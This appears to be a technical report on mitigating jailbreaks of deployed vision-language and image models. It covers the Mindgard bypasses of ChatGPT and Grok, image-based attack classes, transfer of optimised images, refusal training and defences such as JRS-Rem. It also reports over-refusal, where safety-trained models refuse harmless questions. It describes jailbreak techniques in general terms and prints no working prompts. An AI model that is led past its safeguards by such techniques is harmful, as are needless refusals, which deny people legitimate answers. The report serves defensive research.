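# Mitigating jailbreaks in deployed multimodal models when restricting access is the only available fix

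## What is being defended, and what counts as a fix

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some related systems also produce or edit images. Companies offer these systems to the public under policies that forbid certain outputs, such as sexual images of real people. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce output its developer's policy forbids.

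There are four main defences. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that it refuses forbidden requests. A defensive prompt is text that the operator adds to the model's instructions for the same purpose. A filter is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Access control is any limit on who may use a model, which functions they may use, from where, or how often. Operators and governments can limit access without understanding the attack, so this option is available when a bypass is public and no repair is ready.

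That situation arose twice in the summer of 2026. In June, the British security company Mindgard showed the BBC that a lightly altered prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers replied that small changes of wording still got through, as TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported. A month later the same technique worked on xAI's Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

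An operator who reads such a report has a running service with many ordinary users, a bypass that works some of the time, and no repair. The operator can leave the image function on while engineers work on a fix, block the reported wording, close the function to some users, or switch it off. To choose well, the operator needs to know what is broken and whether a step available today removes the fault or only keeps people from reaching it.

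### How a request becomes an answer

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a language model and a connecting part between them, as Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, describe. A request passes through them in order:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into vectors, lists of numbers that stand for what each patch of the picture shows. Developers commonly take an encoder that has already learned to match pictures with language.
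2. A projector, a small learned layer, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents its own tokens (the word pieces it reads and writes).
3. The language model processes the converted image and the user's text together, as one sequence.
4. It writes the reply one token at a time.

Some systems use a second model in place of the projector, which describes the picture in words and passes on only the description.

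*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the route from input to output as three functions. Each input Xᵢ, such as a picture or text, goes through its own encoder, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). A fusion function combines the results, Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ), and a decoder produces the output, Y = g(Z). None of these functions compares the request with a written policy. Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model tends to refuse harmful requests, but this tendency can fail on inputs unlike those in training, which include many pictures.

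Early-fusion models process text and image tokens in one network from the start. Liu and colleagues give Chameleon and Emu3 as examples. Emu3 converts text, images and video into one shared set of discrete tokens, and its developers trained a single network on the mixture from scratch. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* also counts Meta's Llama 4 as early-fusion, although by its description Llama 4 keeps both an encoder and a projection step. The software puts placeholders among the words of the prompt, then replaces them with the projected image vectors. The two designs therefore overlap, and they differ mainly in training. An early-fusion model learns from text and images together, whereas a modular model starts with a language model trained on text and adds image vectors later.

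This affects where a defender can intervene. Liu and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the input, the encoder, the generator (the model as a whole) or the output. A company that rents a model through an API can add defences only at the input and output. Someone who holds the weights of a modular VLM can also modify the encoder or the projector separately. In an early-fusion model, the same weights handle pictures and words, so changing how the model treats one may change how it treats the other. NVIDIA adds that filters that only read the text in an image miss meaning the picture conveys without words.

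The model is only one part of the service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), the safety document for an image generator, describes a "safety stack" that OpenAI carried over from the previous version and extended. The product can also search the web while it prepares an image, which gives hostile content another way to enter.

### What is a jailbreak and what is not

Liu and colleagues state the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for inputs x that

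maximise harm(M(x)), subject to tox(x) < ε.

M is the model, harm scores the output, tox scores how openly harmful the input looks, and ε is a threshold below which the input escapes detection. Jain and colleagues instead constrain the size of δ, a change the attacker adds to an input to raise the probability that the output contains forbidden content. This change is often too small for a person to notice. Mindgard's prompt fits the first formula better, since it contained no explicit request for the content the model produced. Neither formula includes a policy, so someone has to decide what the harm score counts. On a commercial service, that is first the developer.

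A rough way to tell a jailbreak from misuse that no safeguard was set up to stop is to make the request plainly. If the model declines but answers a reworked version, the reworked version is a jailbreak. If it answers the plain request, no safeguard was bypassed. Virginia's lawsuit over Grok describes the second situation. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, the complaint cites an estimate of about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December 2025, more than 20,000 of which appeared to depict children. It alleges that the companies left out protections that other developers had adopted. The developer says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse. If the allegation is right, many users needed no jailbreak, and the remedy was to build the missing safeguard.

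An ordinary error also differs from a jailbreak, because the user receives a forbidden output without seeking it. For example, a user might ask for a caption to a holiday photograph and get an obscene one.

Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in third-party content, such as a web page or a stranger's picture, to make a model act against the person using it. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, so suspending their account may stop them, but doing so after a prompt injection would punish the victim. Jain and colleagues distinguish the two by the attacker's goal. Of the 65 works whose experiments they tabulate, 21 target safety and alignment, the category that covers jailbreaks, and 14 target control over the model's behaviour.

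*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for NIST, the US standards institute, draws the boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. According to the OECD's summary, it covers "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection as well as misuse violations. Cisco's summary lists direct prompting as one way to bypass a model's defences and obtain harmful output. On that reading, much of what other writers call jailbreaking is direct prompt injection, so figures for "prompt injection" from different sources may cover different attacks.

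The Mindgard prompt on Grok is a borderline case, but it is more reasonable to call it a jailbreak. Grok's terms of service warn that suggestive input may bring sexual situations or violence into its replies, so the policy arguably did not forbid the pictures. But a warning is not permission, and Grok refused the prompt when Axios tried it, which suggests that some safeguard covers it. Mindgard also got nude or bloody pictures with little or no instruction, and those are closer to ordinary errors.

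The other request concerns Fable 5, an Anthropic model. As a precaution, its safeguards block some cybersecurity tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, and a reported technique got the model to perform one of them. Anthropic (2026) called this a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. It still meets the definition of a jailbreak if Anthropic's policy covers everything its safeguards are set to block. The harm may well have been slight, though Anthropic had an interest in describing it that way. A decision to withdraw a model should depend mostly on how much harm a jailbreak allows, which is a separate question from whether a safeguard failed.

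### Fix, mitigation and workaround

Software security already has terms for the possible responses to a flaw. The standards body OASIS defines them in the Common Security Advisory Framework, a format for publishing security warnings. A vendor fix comes from the product's original author and fully resolves the flaw unless the notice says otherwise. A mitigation reduces the risk without resolving the flaw. A workaround is a configuration that avoids exposure to the flaw, typically used before anyone has issued or even found a better remedy. A vendor can also declare that no remedy is available or that it plans none.

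A fix for a jailbreak removes its cause, so the model no longer gives the forbidden answer no matter how the user words the request. A mitigation makes the jailbreak succeed less often or take more effort. A workaround removes access to the feature the attack uses.

Sources also differ on what "workaround" means. The severity scheme reproduced in CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* defines it as an unofficial solution from someone other than the vendor, and calls an official stopgap a "temporary fix". A developer that switches off its own image function has issued a temporary fix under that scheme but a workaround under OASIS's definition. The OASIS definition suits hosted models better because it depends on what the step does to the fault, regardless of who takes it.

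In this sense, restricting access to a jailbreakable model is never a fix. It is a workaround when it closes the vulnerable function to everyone, and a mitigation when it closes the function to some people or makes attempts more expensive. OASIS lists external access controls among possible mitigations. The broadcaster DW reported such a mitigation in January 2026, when Grok's developer limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. Critics quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) called the limit "insulting" and "not effective", and Virginia alleges that people who paid could still make the images. In June, by contrast, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers. The suspension ended the exposure while it lasted, but it did not change the model's weights.

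OpenAI's added safeguards were also a mitigation, if Mindgard is right that small changes in wording defeated them. Blocking the prompt in a report shows only that this prompt no longer works.

Withdrawing a function counts as a fix in the exceptional case where the function itself is the fault. In July 2026 Meta withdrew a feature that let users generate images from public Instagram accounts, days after launch and following complaints about privacy, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Nobody had bypassed a safeguard, and removing the feature removed the cause of the complaints. In a jailbreak, the operator wants to keep the function and remove only the weakness in it. Calling withdrawal "the only fix" therefore implies both that no real repair exists yet and that no milder step lowers the risk far enough. A milder step can be enough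 even when no real repair exists.

### Who holds which lever

What counts as a fix also depends on who needs it. An integrator builds a product on another company's model and cannot change the model's weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run.

| Party | Refusal training | Defensive prompt | Filter | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes | Yes, on its own service | Yes, on its own service | Accounts, functions, regions or the whole hosted model |
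| Integrator | No | Yes, in its own product | Yes, around its own product | Its own users and functions; it can also drop the model |
| Operator of an open-weight model | Yes, on its own copy | Yes | Yes | Its own service only; other copies keep running |
| Government | Only through orders to others | Only through orders to others | Only through orders to others | Bans on a service, or orders to suspend a model |

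Withdrawing access may therefore be the only strong step left to an integrator, even when the developer still has several. By contrast, an operator of an open-weight model can retrain its copy, but shutting down its service does not affect the copies that others run.

Even a developer's controls do not cover every user. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that OpenAI stops a conversation, and in some cases suspends the account, when it detects a request for child sexual abuse material. These measures apply to personal accounts on the web and mobile apps, but do not currently cover business and education workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps.

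Government restrictions are the least precise. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. The US order on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the model for everyone to comply. The Decoder reported that when the US order ended two weeks later, the model returned first to Anthropic's own platforms, while customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait.

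### Two basic measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that end in a forbidden answer. The two versions can differ a good deal. For example, if a tester words each of 50 harmful requests in four ways, and 20 of the 200 attempts succeed, covering 15 of the requests, the rate is 10 per cent per attempt and 30 per cent per request.

A reported failure rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. In September 2026 the security company White Circle published tests of image generators against an automated attack. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that an attack counted as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules. By that measure, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed in 20.7 per cent of attempts. If the three images were independent, about 7.4 per cent of single images would break the rules,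 since 1 − (1 − 0.074)³ ≈ 0.207.

By the same arithmetic, Axios could see only refusals while Mindgard saw successes. If a prompt works 5 per cent of the time, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten tries all fail, but about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of sixty tries succeeds. The figure for sixty tries is probably too high, because real attempts are not fully independent and a filter that detects a prompt may block it every time, but a handful of refusals is still weak evidence that a service is safe.

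White Circle also found that two newer image models failed more often than their predecessors, which is evidence against treating an upgrade as a fix. Nano Banana 2 failed in 9.5 per cent of attempts, less than half its successor's rate. OpenAI's newer image model failed in 7.8 per cent, against 3.3 per cent for the one before. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two unconfirmed guesses from the researchers: more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put capability ahead of protection.

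The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90 of those. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the filter also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so about eleven in twelve blocked requests are harmless. According to The Decoder, the new filter that Anthropic used after the Fable 5 suspension was trained to block the reported bypass but also rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

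## Why adding images weakens a model's refusals

A VLM that refuses a written request may answer it when an image is attached, even a blank one. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open-weight VLM. Adding a blank image to harmful written requests raised the model's jailbreak success rate by 28.13 per cent, which appears to mean percentage points. The wording stayed the same, so it cannot explain the increase.

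Researchers have proposed several causes. They are compatible with one another, and each explains some attacks better than others.

### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that safety training relies mostly on text. The language model in a modular vision-language model may have learned to refuse before its training with images begins. If that later training contains few harmful requests with images, the model gets little training in refusing them.

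*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this explanation. The researchers optimised images against 30 open-weight VLMs, one at a time. Only some of the underlying language models had been through safety training. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, and safety training made no clear difference to the number of steps. Refusals learned from text therefore gave little protection against these images. The experiment leaves open whether safety training that includes images would do better.

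Another explanation is that an image may put the model in an internal state unlike any it reached during safety training. Each token of a written prompt enters the language model as one of a fixed set of learned vectors, but a projector can produce vectors that match no token. Even a blank image adds such vectors. Jain and colleagues point to a related weakness. A reused image encoder can inherit the faults of ordinary image classifiers, so a picture altered to fool a classifier may also fool the VLM.

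Sometimes an image and text are harmful only in combination. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?" To answer safely, the model has to identify the object and connect it with the question. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety evaluations often miss such cases because they treat the two inputs separately. It adds that existing approaches fail to separate clearly unsafe content from borderline content, so systems either block too much or refuse too little.

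The last cause is that an image is a continuous input. An attacker has to change a written prompt by swapping one token for another, but can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 adjustable values. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, say that this gives attackers a much broader space to work in than text does. In the 2024 experiments, optimising one image against eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one, which suggests that this space is large.

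These causes need different fixes, so a developer who fixes one may not fix the others. A blank image has no hidden meaning or optimised pixels, so unfamiliar internal states or gaps in training are more likely to explain that result. A model can fail on the bleach question without any unusual internal state, just by not putting two facts together.

### The representation-shift account

An image that changes the model's internal state could cause a jailbreak in at least two ways. The model might no longer distinguish the harmful request from a harmless one. Wei and colleagues call this the "safety perception failure" hypothesis and attribute it to earlier studies. They propose instead that the model still represents the request as harmful, but the image moves the model into a state where it does not refuse.

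Wei and colleagues object to the test data in earlier studies, which mostly put the harmful part of a request in a picture and reworded the text to sound harmless. A jailbreak could then result from the new wording rather than the image. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to show in a picture, so the model may never have received a clear request. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the text openly harmful and added images.

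Researchers recorded a model's internal state at the last input token, just before its reply, for 3,000 harmless inputs and 7,290 harmful ones. They sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or complied. In the middle and deep layers of three vision-language models, simple linear classifiers could separate harmless inputs, refused inputs and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly. This suggests that the image did not erase the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, because the jailbreaks would then have been mixed in with the harmless inputs.

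The next step was to measure how far an image pushes a request towards compliance. Let h(x) be the internal state for a request with its image, and h(x′) the state for the same text alone. At each layer, the calculation is:

- Δh = h(x) − h(x′), the whole change that the image causes;
- d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖, the direction from the average refused input to the average jailbreak, scaled to length 1;
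- s = Δh · d, the part of the change that lies along this direction.

Dividing s by the length of Δh gives a score between −1 and 1. Jailbreaks tended to score above 0.3 and harmless inputs below 0.1. Both the score and the attack success rate rose when pictures showed more harmful content or matched the text more closely.

If the score exceeds 0.2, a defence called JRS-Rem subtracts s·d from the model's internal state before the model writes its first token. Suppose an image moves the state by 10 units, of which 4 lie along d. The score is 0.4, so JRS-Rem removes those 4 units and keeps the rest of the change, which carries most of the information about the picture. JRS-Rem doesn't change the model's weights, and 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals are enough to estimate d.

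The table gives attack success rates before and after the defence on three public sets of harmful requests. The rate is the share of requests for which at least two of three automatic judges rated the answer harmful. Each image combined a generated picture with a harmful keyword.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
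| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% → 2.8% | 20.6% → 3.7% | 20.5% → 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model in the table, answered few of these requests even without the defence. Better safety training could explain this, and so could training on requests like those in the public sets. Either way, LLaVA's very high undefended rates are a poor guide to current models. The defence also had less room to reduce harmful answers on Qwen3-VL-8B, and it lowered the model's accuracy on a set of science questions slightly, from 86.8 to 85.3 per cent. LLaVA's accuracy on the same questions did not change.

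The best evidence for the account comes from interventions on LLaVA. Removing half of the shift along d cut the jailbreak success rate on HADES from 84.9 to 46.2 per cent, and removing all of it cut the rate to 12.4 per cent. Removing an equally large component in a random direction left the rate at 84.2 per cent. Adding a shift along d turned 68 to 80 per cent of previously refused requests into jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6 per cent for a shift in a random direction. Shifts along d therefore affect whether the model refuses, at least in LLaVA.

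It is less certain that the model "recognises" the harm in any strong sense, because a classifier can find information in a model's internal state that the model does not use when generating its reply. Wei and colleagues also report safety warnings in many jailbroken answers, but they counted warnings by searching for set phrases. These include "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless instructions.

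Several findings would count against the account:

- Larger models might show jailbreaks whose internal states lie among those of harmless requests. Wei and colleagues tested nothing above 19 billion parameters.
- An attack might succeed without a large shift along d. They tried one attack designed with full knowledge of the defence, and it succeeded on at most 14 of 100 requests, against 12 for an attack that ignored the defence. This is encouraging, but it is a single attack design on a single model.
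- The defence might work by making the model refuse anything that looks dangerous. The three tests of usefulness cover ordinary tasks such as science questions and reading text in images, so they reveal little about over-refusal.

There is some evidence that both explanations are partly right. When the harmful part of the request was in the picture, attacks on LLaVA still succeeded 35.3 per cent of the time on HADES despite the defence, about three times the rate for openly harmful text. In some of these cases, the model may not have recognised the harm at all. But the rate for InternVL-Chat-19B on the same test was only 3.6 per cent, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

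Even if the account is correct, an integrator cannot use the defence, because it requires reading and changing the model's internal states. The defence also does not stop text-only jailbreaks, because it corrects only changes that an image causes.

### Attack classes and transfer between models

Attacks that use images fall into a few broad classes:

- Text rendered in images puts forbidden wording into the picture, where a check on the written prompt does not see it.
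- Split requests divide the meaning between picture and text, so that neither part looks harmful alone.
- Optimised pixels are patterns that software has adjusted to make a forbidden answer more likely.

Research on attacks against multimodal models focuses mostly on images. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they do not show that images are the weakest input.

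The classes of attack differ in the access they require. Rendered text and split requests need only ordinary access to the service. Optimising pixels usually requires the model's weights, which the developer of a hosted model keeps private. An attacker can instead optimise an image on an open-weight model and try it on the hosted one. The risk to a hosted service from this class therefore depends heavily on transfer, meaning how often an image made for one model works on another.

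In 2024 the evidence suggested that jailbreak images rarely transferred between models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open-weight VLMs and found that an optimised image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Optimising an image against eight different VLMs at once made it work on all eight but did not help it transfer to others.

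VLMs with the same starting weights and overlapping training data were the exception. An image made for one raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent for the model it was made for. An image made with eight close relatives of a target came near the maximum score on most targets, but failed against a VLM whose developers had trained the projector separately before training the whole system. An open-weight model that closely resembles a hosted one could therefore help an attacker, though the researchers had no exact definition of "highly similar".

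Training the same VLM further also weakened the attack. After two more passes through the training data, the image raised the score only from a baseline of about 30 per cent to about 40. A routine update might stop a particular image from working without removing the weakness, since someone with the new weights could optimise another image.

Text jailbreaks transfer between models more easily than optimised images do. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that every text jailbreak transferred in tests on eight pairs of VLMs from different families, with varied image encoders and language models. Its subtitle distinguishes attacks in "data space" from those in "representation space". All the models read text in much the same form, whereas an optimised image acts through vectors particular to one model. By this reasoning, text rendered in a picture should transfer better than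 optimised pixels, because any model that can read the picture receives the same words.

Cui and colleagues claim that a single image, optimised on only one open-weight VLM, can work for many harmful requests and on models from other families. This challenges the idea that optimised images work only on the model they were made with. Their tests included the commercial models GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. On average, the image succeeded more often than images from earlier optimisation methods.

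This does not overturn the 2024 findings, because Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming transfer was impossible. Earlier methods transferred so poorly that outperforming them is a modest achievement. The three commercial models are also small and well behind the current leaders. Still, an operator should no longer assume that keeping the weights private protects a model from optimised images. Switching off image uploads would stop these images but not text jailbreaks, which transfer more reliably.

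### The MLCommons resilience gap

Most of the experiments above tested one technique or defence at a time. MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests for AI systems, has tried to build a common measure. It published a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 and keeps the specific attacks secret to protect the test. Goel and colleagues define its main measure as follows:

resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

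The safe rate is the share of answers that an automatic evaluator judges not to violate the benchmark's safety standard. The same evaluator judges the answers to plain requests and the answers given under attack. A model that gives 90 safe answers out of 100 to plain requests and 70 out of 100 under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

The VLM test paired each of 200 images with two English wordings, one asking whether the user should do something and the other stating an intention to do it, which made 400 prompts. The bleach example comes from this set. Software then altered the prompts with two attack tactics, and the testers ran the original and altered versions on five open-weight VLMs, whose names they withheld.

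The average safe rate fell from 83.25 to 57.98 per cent. It fell most for prompts about suicide and self-harm, from 93.25 to 63.38 per cent, and least for prompts about violent crimes, from 74.00 to 60.43 per cent.

Results varied widely around the average. One tactic produced a violating answer every time on one VLM and never on another. The other tactic lowered the safe rate on all five by 3 to 20 per cent. One VLM was safer under attack than without it. Goel and colleagues suggest that a system may detect an attack, or that an altered prompt may confuse it into giving a harmless answer. With only five models and two tactics, a different selection could have given a quite different average.

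The evaluator also makes mistakes. It reads a human-written description of each image instead of seeing the image. On the unaltered prompts it passed 5.5 per cent of violating answers and flagged 9.0 per cent of safe ones. If these rates also held under attack, correcting for them would widen the gap to about 30 points. But the related evaluator for text models was much less accurate on attack prompts, with error rates of 17.1 and 29.7 per cent. If the VLM evaluator were equally unreliable under attack, the corrected gap would be only about 14 points. Attacks would lower safety in both cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

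The gap does not measure the effect of adding an image, because the prompts contain an image both with and without the attack. Comparing it with the benchmark's text track does not isolate that effect either. The 39 language models in that track fell from 79.89 to 60.07 per cent, about 20 points, but they faced different prompts, more kinds of harm and many more tactics. To isolate the effect of an image, a tester has to give the same model the same words with and without it, as in the blank-image comparison on LLaVA.

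## Teaching or telling the model to refuse

Refusal training changes a model's behaviour in every product that uses the new weights. A defensive prompt works only in products where an operator adds it, but an integrator can add one within a few hours.

Training a model to refuse often removes nearly all failures on a standard test. But in several experiments, many of the failures came back when researchers reworded a request or changed how a picture looked.

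### How refusal training works

A VLM usually inherits some tendency to refuse from its language model, but training it to handle images can weaken that tendency, even for plain text. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with its language model, Vicuna-7B. On 200 unsafe questions without images, Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5 per cent and LLaVA 26.5 per cent. The researchers then retrained LLaVA without the 247 training examples that a classifier had flagged as harmful, but it still failed to refuse 22.5 per cent. Harmful examples seem to explain only a small part of the increase, unless the classifier missed many of them.

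To restore refusals, a developer first collects harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. This is harder with images than with text alone, because the harm can be in the picture, in the question or only in the combination. Pairing the same harmless picture with both a harmless and a harmful question helps, because the model then can't decide whether to refuse from the picture alone.

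The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the desired replies. For a picture x_I, a text x_T and a desired reply y, the loss is

ℓ = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x_T, x_I).

The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each token yᵢ of the desired reply. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the whole objective as

minimise ℓ_u(θ; D_u) + γ ℓ_r(θ; D_r).

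Here θ stands for the model's weights, D_u for the unsafe requests and D_r for the ordinary examples that should keep the model useful. A larger γ gives usefulness more priority.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only good replies. Preference optimisation gives it two replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss is

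L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))].

- x is the request, including any picture.
- y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is a refusal. For a harmless request, it is a useful answer, and the rejected reply can be a needless refusal.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability of a reply under the model in training, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a frozen copy from before this training.
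- Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less likely a reply has become.
- β scales the difference between the two logarithms. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the frozen copy to reach the same loss.
- σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the scaled difference into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal 20 times as likely as before and the harmful answer one tenth as likely, the scaled difference is 0.1 × (log 20 − log 0.1), or about 0.53. The loss then falls to about 0.46.

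Some developers also train a model to reason about their policy before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The developer puts the policy into the prompt, has a model write out its reasoning and its reply, and keeps the examples that a second model rates highly. It then trains the model on these examples with the policy text removed, so the model has to recall the policy. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to reward replies that follow the policy. This training might make refusals depend more on what a request means and less on how it is worded. LLaVA-1.5 and similar early VLMs answer without such reasoning, so experiments on them can't show how well the method works for images.

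### VLGuard

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, which they describe as the first public set of safety examples for VLMs. It covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. The training set has 977 harmful images, each with one question, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one safe and one unsafe question. GPT-4 with vision wrote the questions and answers, which make about 3,000 pairs.

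The researchers added VLGuard to a model's original training data or used it for a short extra round of training afterwards. The table gives results for the extra round. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question about a harmless picture | 87.5% → 0.9% | 88.2% → 5.2% |
| Harmful picture | 72.6% → 0.2% | 87.3% → 12.4% |
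| Forbidden request rendered as text in a picture | 90.4% → 0% | 93.6% → 2.0% |
| Text-only request with an added instruction to comply | 78.3% → 13.1% | 22.5% → 4.8% |

These are large gains for so little data. In a smaller experiment with 500 images, Zong and colleagues left everything about privacy out of the training set, and the model still refused all the harmful privacy pictures in the test.

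Text-only safety examples were much less useful. They cut LLaVA's failure rate on plain harmful text from 6.5 per cent to zero, but on text rendered in pictures only from 90.4 to 87.0 per cent. This supports the explanation that refusals learned from text may not carry over to images.

The tests in the first two rows of the table are easier than they look, because their questions came from the same image collections and question-writing procedure as the training questions. A model could do well on them by learning how VLGuard's harmful questions are usually worded.

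### Surface cues and over-refusal

Chen and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on VLGuard had learned to use a question's opening word as evidence of whether to refuse. More than 80 per cent of VLGuard's harmless questions opened with the same word, while some other opening words were much more common among harmful ones. "Share" occurred only in harmful requests. The researchers call the resulting appearance of safety a "safety mirage".

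They tested it by rewording requests to give them misleading openings. For each harmful request, they tried three rewordings and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a relevant, unsafe answer. For harmless questions, they used one rewording and counted refusals.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests answered: original wording | Harmful requests answered: reworded | Harmless questions refused: original wording | Harmless questions refused: reworded |
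|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard mixed into training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| VLGuard added afterwards | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |

Part of the increase for harmful requests comes from having three tries, since the untrained model's rate also rose. But rewordings without the misleading opening had little effect on the trained model, so extra tries cannot explain most of the increase. When the researchers replaced the opening word with a blank, the model became more likely to refuse the reworded harmful requests and less likely to refuse the harmless ones.

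A more elaborate attack, which added a string of tokens that software had optimised to make LLaVA comply, succeeded less often. It worked 5.5 per cent of the time against the model with VLGuard mixed into its training data. A developer who tested only against that attack would have concluded that the training worked well.

Fine-tuning trains the model to refuse harmful examples without specifying which feature of each example should trigger the refusal. If an opening word, a topic or a kind of picture occurs mostly in harmful examples, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever that feature appears. It then also refuses harmless requests that have the feature and may answer harmful requests that lack it.

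Adding ordinary examples to the safety training data reduces needless refusals because training then penalises them. Zong and colleagues measured this with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. LLaVA answered 91.2 per cent of them before safety training and 41.6 per cent after training on VLGuard alone. With 5,000 examples from LLaVA's original training data added, it answered 80.8 per cent. With text-only examples from another source instead, it answered 81.1 per cent.

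Standard tests of usefulness did not detect this damage, because they contain few questions that resemble harmful ones. The model's average score on image tasks was 61.4 before safety training and 61.6 after training on VLGuard alone, even though it refused more than half of the dangerous-sounding questions after that training. An operator who checks a new version only on standard tests could therefore ship a model that refuses legitimate questions from nurses, chemistry teachers and programmers.

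The same safety data can also affect two models differently. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed helpful after training on VLGuard, but InternVL2-8B became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful. The paper attributes LLaVA's better result to the ordinary examples in the mixture, which came from LLaVA's own training data. Developers of other models may have to find a new balance of safety and ordinary examples.

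LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and a commercial developer with larger and more varied data could keep its model from relying on a cue as crude as an opening word, but subtler cues are harder to rule out. Mindgard reported that small changes of wording got past OpenAI's added safeguards. That is consistent with reliance on such cues, although OpenAI has not published enough to show whether this was the cause.

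### Unlearning harmful answers

Unlearning tries to suppress the harmful answer itself instead of only teaching the model when to refuse. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether a developer could do this with text alone. They reasoned that every input to a modular VLM passes through its language model, so a change there might also cover pictures. They trained only the language model, with the loss

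L = −0.5 ℓ_harm + ℓ_refuse + ℓ_utility.

The first term has a minus sign, so training makes the harmful answer less likely. The second makes a refusal more likely. The third measures how far the model's output on ordinary questions has moved from the original model's, and training keeps this distance small.

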